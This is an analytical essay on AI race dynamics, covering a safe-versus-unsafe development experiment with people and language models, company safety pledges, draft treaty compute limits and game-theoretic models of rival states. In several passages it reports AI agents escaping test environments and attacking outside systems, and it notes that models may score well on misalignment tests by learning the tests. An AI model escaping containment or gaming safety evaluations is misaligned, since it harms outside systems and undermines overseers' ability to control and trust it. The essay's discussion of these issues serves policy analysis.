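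In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game would last nine rounds on average.

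The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. Every round also paid a little: 1 point each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and 2.4 against 0.6 if only one chose Unsafe. The price of Unsafe play came at the end, when a winner or tied player could suffer a setback that wiped out all their points. The chance of a setback was

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

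The winner's maximum chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race faced no such risk, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

The size of the risk changes what kind of game this is. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and each player sticks to one kind of development throughout. The rules then give a player these expected points:

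| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so there is hardly a dilemma. At 60% and 90%, a player who must choose Safe or Unsafe for the whole game does best by matching the rival, as in an assurance game. The actual game was more complicated because players could switch between rounds.

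Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict how often they played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. People played Unsafe almost equally often at 60% and 90%, and their results in an earlier gambling task did not predict their choices. A 10% group, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe more often than the other two. So people responded somewhat to risk, but not to the increase from 60% to 90%, even though it would cut the expected points of two Unsafe players from 27 to 7.

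This result doesn't fit the theory well. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population as players copy one another. At its main setting, the model predicts a switch from mostly Unsafe play at 60% to mostly Safe play at 90%. But it fits the data best at a setting where players barely respond to points. At that setting, a player who compares their strategy with one that earns 50 points more has a 62% chance of switching to it, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

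The study takes its title from the results of analyses the researchers had not planned. They examined 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For someone who had just played Safe, the difference was about as large as a rise from a 50% to a 65% chance of choosing Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han ran two full versions of this analysis. In the version that accounts for each player's first move, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but the result only just passes the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048). In the version without the first move, it doesn't pass (p = 0.11). Both figures apply to rounds that followed a Safe choice by both players. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against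 a Safe rival, the estimate reverses, and those who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

Even the response to rivals is uncertain. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be generally more Unsafe than others, the effect narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). The researchers also warn that each choice depends on everything earlier in the game, so these figures do not show that one player's move caused the other's.

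Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so the results show only how people behaved while competing. Without a comparison group of people developing the technology alone, the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful.

The risk was also private, in that only the winner was harmed by their own recklessness. This matters even more for AI, where a shared catastrophe would harm the losers too. People might take more care when the risk also falls on others, or less care because they would bear only part of the harm.

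### Language models in the same race

A team that included both researchers had language models play the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. In each race, copies of the same model played both companies.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
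| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The averages don't show how much individual people varied. Some almost always chose Safe and others almost always chose Unsafe, while most of the models stayed within a narrow range. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its choices were close to those that would earn the most points on average, and much closer than the human players' choices were.

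The models were also very easy to steer. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, on a six-level scale from cautious to bold. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitude to risk had made almost no difference. A company that let AI agents decide how much testing to do might therefore get very different answers depending on the wording of their instructions.

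The models did not choose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose. GPT-5-nano chose it 16% of the time in three-player races, 27% in four-player races and 22% in five-player races, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. But the payoffs changed along with the number of players, so these results are weak evidence on whether extra competitors add to the danger, which economists dispute.

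It is also unclear how well the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The seven models in the comparison may well have done better. Even so, I would treat their choices as evidence of how particular systems respond to particular prompts, and rely on AI companies' own conduct for evidence of how those companies behave.

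### What companies have promised and done

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Most race models would predict this, since a company that stops alone gives up its position to its rivals. But the change alone doesn't show that competition caused it. Nine months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gave three reasons for still opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and it seems possible to build it safely. Only the first reason concerns a race, which is between states.

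Many people inside the companies wanted help slowing down. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about AI that automates AI research. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. They signed as individuals, so the letter did not commit their employers. IFP thinks some preparation is justified, but it criticises the letter for giving no specific evidence for its claims and for using "pacing" so loosely that it could cover many policies.

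Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

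The essay proposes three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed immediately only to the first step. Evaluators take up some staff time and reduce a company's privacy, but they need not slow it down much. Anthropic's commitment to the step that would slow it down substantially depends on rivals taking that step too. This split would make sense in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

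Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, says the companies are in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. If both would slow down given that assurance, they are in an assurance game, which is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma. Martin also points to pressure from financial markets, which many race models leave out. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay.

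OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would put off its share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors and launching products designed to make AI more independent.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

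1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

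The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and includes no new regulatory requirements, penalties, or limits on the speed of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the White House event, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

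Under the race models, the accord does little to change anyone's incentives, and Gan expects it to have little effect on speed. A company that cuts its testing short to beat a rival still gets the full benefit of arriving first. Outside auditors might build trust by reassuring each company that the others are being careful, but under the fourth layer they report to the board of the company they audit. Unless competitors also see the findings, OpenAI learns little about whether Google is keeping its word.

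The accord could still prevent accidents, which would be worthwhile even if it didn't slow any company down. For example, a team that checks whether the monitoring works might catch a misconfigured test before an agent gets onto the internet.

### A six-week delay

Anthropic then chose on its own to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Amodei announced on 30 November that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to improve the security around the model and its alignment, which means getting it to act as its developers intend. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few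 months apart.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose members supplied the starting figures for Gan's scenario, estimates with its model that the 42-day delay in one Anthropic training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The forecast effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research and development continued during the delay.

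The group's modelling favours a different measure, a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to develop more capable ones. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait. Lifland expects that keeping this wait in place throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slowdown, so even the longer wait would not be nearly enough.

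The delay is consistent with the race models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. Fudenberg and Koh also predict that a leader will sometimes slow down alone if the hazard is high enough. A company near the front that gives up six weeks of a lead of perhaps a few months is behaving much as these models predict. It would be much harder to reconcile the models with a company giving up more than its whole lead.

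It is also unclear why Anthropic grew more cautious between February and November, since competition had hardly eased. Amodei attributes the change to increased danger. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, but almost any change in behaviour could be explained by some change in executives' private beliefs about the hazard.

### Competition that rewards safety

Competition might also make AI safer. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has given companies a strong reason to build better alignment tools. One is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through long, realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery. A second model scores the results, which gives developers a number they can try to improve. During 2025, the scores for misaligned behaviour fell substantially at Anthropic,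 Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable.

Amodei's November essay describes another way this could work, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and have many offers, but the account comes from a chief executive whose strategy depends on it. Amodei also admits that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

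Rinehart's evidence shows that safety measures can improve during a race, but not that the race caused the improvement. xAI faced the same competitors, yet Rinehart calls its record "a different story altogether". Scores may also have improved partly because models learned to do well on this kind of test. Writing in April, Rinehart cautioned that the trend might not hold as capabilities grew. The attack on Hugging Face came three months later, and Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

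Both sides may be right about different kinds of safety. Customers can tell when a coding agent deletes the wrong files and can switch to a competitor, so competition gives the developer a reason to prevent such failures. It is harder for them to tell whether the developer did enough to prevent a rare catastrophe, and most of the people harmed by one would not be customers. Race models are mainly about this second kind of harm, which nobody pays extra to avoid, so falling rates of everyday misbehaviour are good news but don't refute the models' predictions.

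### Who gains from restraint

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of Amodei's call for everyone to slow down, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he made it. Karpf agrees that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but asks why the racing companies should be trusted to police themselves. A slowdown could also benefit the leading company by making it harder for rivals to catch up.

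The call for restraint does not show whether its motive was safety or commercial advantage, because both would lead to the same request. The details of a proposal are somewhat more informative. Audits, risk assessments and embedded evaluators have large fixed costs, which a company worth a trillion dollars can absorb more easily than a new competitor can. A waiting period before a new model is allowed to help build its successor would probably disadvantage the company with the best model most. Amodei's outline for legislation contains both kinds of rule. A plan meant only to protect a leading company's commercial position would have little reason to include the waiting period, although the company might accept one if it expected the other rules to keep newcomers out.

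### How to tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be records of how long companies test their models and what they do when a competitor is about to release one. If a company that plans eight weeks of testing regularly cuts this to five when a rival's launch is near, but keeps to eight at other times, competition is a likely cause. If it cuts testing just as often in quiet periods, impatience or overconfidence would be a better explanation. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report is evidence of poor judgement about safety, but competition may not have been the cause.

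Embedded evaluators could collect such records if companies let them see the original schedules as well as the final results. They could also help test Rinehart's argument by comparing the failures that customers notice with failures during internal use, which customers rarely see. If competition mainly rewards visible reliability, the failures customers notice should decline faster. Similar progress on both would suggest that companies care about more than their sales, or that the same methods fix both.

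One way to test whether calls for restraint protect incumbents is to watch what a company supports after it loses the lead. Anthropic's case for a speed limit would be more convincing if it still wanted one when it was six months behind. If its rivals respond to the November delay by postponing their own training, that would support the idea that one company's caution can spread. If they use the time to catch up, companies will have another reason to wait for a rule that binds everyone.

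Researchers could fill some of the gaps more easily by rerunning the human experiment with two new groups. In one, players would have no rival, which would show whether competition itself makes people less careful. In the other, one player's setback would wipe out both players' points, which would bring the game much closer to the catastrophe that the race models describe.

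## Why governments struggle to agree on limits

No authority above governments can impose a safety rule on them, so they have to agree on one among themselves. For an agreement to last, they need a shared view of the danger, something they can define and limit, a way to check each other's compliance, a penalty for cheating, and some confidence that rivals will not withdraw.

Governments have agreed to limit some weapons through arms control treaties. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for AI, with specific numbers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly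 for decades. They admit that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

### Agreeing that there is a danger

Despite their many disagreements, American and Soviet leaders had both seen hydrogen bombs explode. Governments have no comparable evidence about superintelligence because nobody has seen one, and experts give very different odds that one would be disastrous. As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept a halt.

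Official statements have since expressed more alarm. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. That month the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. In Washington, the title of the September accord with AI companies had included the term "super intelligence".

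Roussel and colleagues read earlier signs, such as open letters from researchers and new government safety institutes, as evidence that an agreement is becoming more feasible. They may be right, but words are weak evidence of what a government would give up, and a government can sincerely fear losing control of AI and still fear its rival more.

### Finding something to limit

Missile treaties limit things that inspectors can count. Chemical weapons are harder to limit because many of the ingredients have civilian uses. Nobody can reliably predict what an AI system will be able to do before training it, so it is hard to limit capability directly. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is easier to define and roughly tracks capability.

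| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

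The treaty's main limit is strict enough to forbid making another model on the scale of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained using about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. It made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships.

Limits on AI training would become outdated faster than limits on warships, because better methods have historically cut the computing needed to reach a given AI capability by a factor of about three each year. If this continued, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would therefore also have to stop research that reduces the computing needed for training, along with work on better AI chips. They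 dislike this part of their plan. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Officials would interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

Software is also easy to copy. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit and published many of them for anyone to download. No treaty could recall those files, so this one lets people keep using them and restricts only further training.

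That compromise works only if existing models are fairly harmless to use. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can automate much of AI research, governments would have to police how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. Less than a year later, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. If that effect is already large, it is too late to rely on limits on training alone.

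### Counting chips and checking what they do

Limits on AI would be easier to verify in one respect: frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominate the supply of the fast memory that the chips need. China's own supply chain is growing, but Scher and colleagues still think monitors could track new chips from the factory.

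Existing chips are the harder problem. The treaty would give countries 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would stay on site with tamper-proof cameras and power meters, and could rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched what was declared.

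The number 16 comes from the training limits. At an optimistic but realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be slow to reach the larger figure.

A medium-sized data centre is more worrying. Scher and colleagues think one with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. On their assumptions about speed, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. The treaty could therefore fail at a cluster size that its designers aren't sure anyone could detect. A government could hide a cluster more easily than a smuggler could, because it controls the police responsible for finding it.

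Inspectors who find a chip still can't tell how it is being used, because the same hardware can answer customers' questions or train a new model. They could connect chips with slow cables to make training harder, since it has needed much faster links than running a finished model. Chips that report their own use would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, foreign inspectors would have to enter data centres and, for some training runs, examine the code and data. Armies and intelligence agencies would want special treatment for their data centres, which other countries might think unfair.

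Governments have handled verification problems before by exempting what they could not check. The 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could similarly exempt small computing clusters at first, but unlike underground test sites, these clusters become more useful every year as AI methods improve.

How reliable verification needs to be depends on how much harm a single failure could do. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most people still credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so a treaty on superintelligence with the same record would have failed completely. A government worried mainly about AI-assisted cyberattacks could accept much weaker verification.

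### Punishing cheats and keeping rivals in

Members of the coalition would refuse to sell chips to outsiders and could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence. If that failed, they could disrupt the project by other means. The treaty also rewards members by letting them keep AI chips and use them under supervision.

This might work against a small country, but it is less clear how it would work against the United States and China, the two that matter most. The coalition's executive council would start with only those two as members and could act only when both agreed, so it could hardly punish either. The main deterrent would be that if one cheated, the other would start racing again or take action of its own.

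A country that left the agreement could also resume AI development quickly. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues propose keeping both because existing AI is useful, and accept that a country could break out sooner as a result. Governments would then find it harder to trust each other to stay in, since they might get little warning before one left.

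Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would also give up benefits from better AI, surrender the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. Governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but Scher and colleagues think that leaving superintelligence to a few company executives would be more dangerous for democracy. That argument depends on their belief that superintelligence is coming soon. A reader who doubts this would see very little benefit in return for accepting a large surveillance system.

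### Three models of rival states

Economists and political scientists have reached opposite answers about whether governments would want an agreement like this, mostly because they make different assumptions about what happens when one state holds back.

Roussel and colleagues are the most hopeful. Each of two states either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe but slows it down, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. C is how bad a catastrophe would be, as a multiple of how good it would be to win safely. Suppose the states are level, the loser gets nothing and small leads usually decide the race. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races against a paused rival raises its chance to about 82%, so it compares

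pausing: 0.5

racing: 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

Pausing is better when C is above about 1.6. If the rival is racing, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, and it would do so only if C were above about 8.9. Between those values the states are in an assurance game. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give the following thresholds for level rivals:

| | A state pauses if its rival pauses | A state pauses even if its rival races |
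|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, small leads usually decisive | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Loser gets 30% of the winner's benefit | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, luck matters more | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

These thresholds are low if the catastrophe is human extinction. Governments that believed the model's assumptions should already be looking for a way to pause. Most aren't, so they presumably doubt either that racing is so dangerous or that pausing would make AI safe. The 15% figure is a loose reading of expert surveys, whose median estimate for extinction is closer to 5%.

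In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan considers two states on the verge of deploying AI. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 2, and the state that loses the race gets nothing. Going first is better than going second if the AI is worth more than 2.5, because 80% of its value then exceeds the cost of deploying it. But if a catastrophe would do 50 in damage to each state, deployment is worth the risk only if the AI is worth more than 15. Between 2.5 and 15, the range Tan calls the "suicide region", states deploy at an expected loss. Doubling the damage raises the upper threshold to 27.5 but doesn't change the lower one, because a catastrophe would hit both states whichever of them deployed.

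Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't attack can hope to avoid war. A state has even more reason to go first if it believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, going first lowers its expected losses by a tenth of 50, or 5. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even a worthless AI to stop its rival from going first.

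*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can learn. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of a technology, one it understands fairly well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. If it waits long enough, it can deploy without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by e, a measure of enmity that is always below 1.

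Suppose two states are level in the race and both are waiting. Each expects to lose half the time, for an average harm of e/2, where e is the level of enmity and a disaster counts as a harm of 1. If one state deploys the weaker version early, it has a 50% chance of ending the race, including a 5% chance of disaster. One in ten of the attempts that end the race is therefore a disaster, for an average harm of 0.1. Deploying early is the better choice when e/2 is more than 0.1, which means enmity above 0.2. Below that level, both states can wait without a treaty, as long as the strongest version is too risky to be tempting.

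When enmity is greater, the most dangerous competitor is often one that is behind but close enough to win by cutting corners. If it caught up, it could be more careful, and if it fell further back, it might give up. Safer technology can also increase the overall risk, because states may use it with less restraint. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, states always use their strongest version when each use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, and show more restraint above that. Safety research that cut the risk per use from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

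The papers disagree about what a state achieves by waiting. Tan assumes that a state's rival will deploy anyway, so waiting achieves nothing. For Stafford and colleagues, waiting gives both sides time to learn. Roussel and colleagues make the optimistic assumption that a pause removes all the danger from a state's own AI. They also have each state choose only once, whereas Tan's states are already in a position to deploy and cannot agree to hold off.

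These could describe different moments in the same race. Tan expects verification to calm the race while both states are far from AGI, but to set off a sprint when one learns that the other is close. If so, governments have a better chance of agreeing early, though the danger is least obvious then.

States would be less tempted to rush if the loser were guaranteed a larger share of the AI's value. With Tan's numbers above, that share would have to be about 45% before both states waited as long as would be best for them together. But the loser would probably not believe such a promise, because a winner with overwhelming power would have little reason to keep it. To avoid this commitment problem, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests that the leader share other technical discoveries during the race, for as long as the laggard stays away from the dangerous technology. Either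 state can then stop cooperating if the other cheats. When the gains from winning are large, however, this works only if the gap between the two states is moderate.

### What governments have signed so far

Governments have signed many statements about AI, but few restrict anything. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined to, even though it was non-binding.

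The United States and China agreed on one narrow point in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was worth making, but neither government had to give up much, because neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. They set up no inspections, and both remain free to use AI to advise the people who decide.

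In September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, but on 9 November President Macron hosted his own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it with France, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), they promised to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

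Neither the United States nor China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, signed Macron's Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Google and Meta didn't sign either. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies that signed promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no common limits on risk. Less than a week later, the United States joined eight partners in a separate agreement to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report relayed in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*.

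At United Nations talks in Geneva on 21 November, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that experts have two years to write the text and that nobody has decided whether it will be binding. Two days later, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A year is very short for this kind of diplomacy, given that the talks on autonomous weapons took 13 years to reach the drafting stage.

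### Does talk of a race get in the way?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing. Such talk encourages governments to see safety as a delay and other countries' progress as a threat, and they may then start the race they feared. In the late 1950s, for example, empty Soviet boasts helped speed up the missile race.

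Others think the rivalry is real and that ignoring it is dangerous. They draw on an old idea about military power, that the strongest country can deter attack, to argue that slowing down for safety checks leaves a country exposed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) sets out this argument in order to criticise it. After thousands of people signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plans to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. Even Scher and colleagues think that if America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

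The possibility that China would keep developing AI is a good argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against stopping together. People who make this argument often extend it to a joint stop without showing that China would refuse a deal or cheat on it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that race rhetoric increases competition also has a gap. Chips, money and military advantage would give governments reasons to compete even without that rhetoric, and nobody has shown how much the rhetoric adds.

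AI races may do the most harm through secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research and encourages both to hide their work. A government that expects a race has reason to build secret data centres, and each one makes a later treaty harder to verify.

The dispute over distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, shows how mistrust and competition reinforce each other. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one US official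 said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If American officials are right that some Chinese companies depend on American models for their progress, the case for racing is a little weaker. If American models stopped improving, those companies could still catch up, but they would find it harder to overtake them. The officials have mostly concluded instead that they need to guard the technology better.

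### Old obstacles and new ones

AI is not to blame for all of this. In the Geneva talks, the United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Great powers have long been reluctant to give up weapons they might want and to let foreign inspectors into secret sites. When the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025, that was also an ordinary policy choice, since the statement would have required no difficult inspections.

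Limits on AI are harder to agree on than limits on earlier weapons mainly because they go out of date faster. A limit on missile launchers still means roughly the same thing after two years of negotiation. At the historical rate of progress, the computing needed for a given AI capability falls to about a ninth in that time, so a limit on computing would be out of date before diplomats agreed on it. Agreement is also harder because published models can't be recalled and civilian companies own most of the hardware. However, only a small number of factories make the chips, which gives governments an unusual advantage for as long as that remains true.

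Chatham House, a British foreign affairs institute, has raised the possibility that governments will need a crisis before they agree on limits. The 1963 test ban offers some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frightening accident would help by making leaders take the harm from a catastrophe more seriously. Tan expects such an accident to change little unless governments respond by penalizing unsafe deployment or sharing the rewards of winning. A state convinced that its rival was the careless one might even speed up its own AI development.

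The months after OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in July 2026 were a small test of whether such an incident would lead governments to agree on limits. By the end of November there had been a company accord at the White House, a declaration in Paris and a plea from the head of the United Nations. None of these set a limit on how powerful an AI system anyone may build. The attack may not have prompted them, since other things were happening at the same time.

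## How a sudden shift in power could lead to war

When governments can't agree on limits, one of them may start to pull far ahead. A rival that is falling behind might decide to fight while it still has a fair chance rather than face a much stronger opponent later. Political scientists call this preventive war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. AI could create the same temptation if a government believed that a foreign project would soon leave it at a rival's mercy.

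### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end would do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. Each expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, so any peaceful split that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both.

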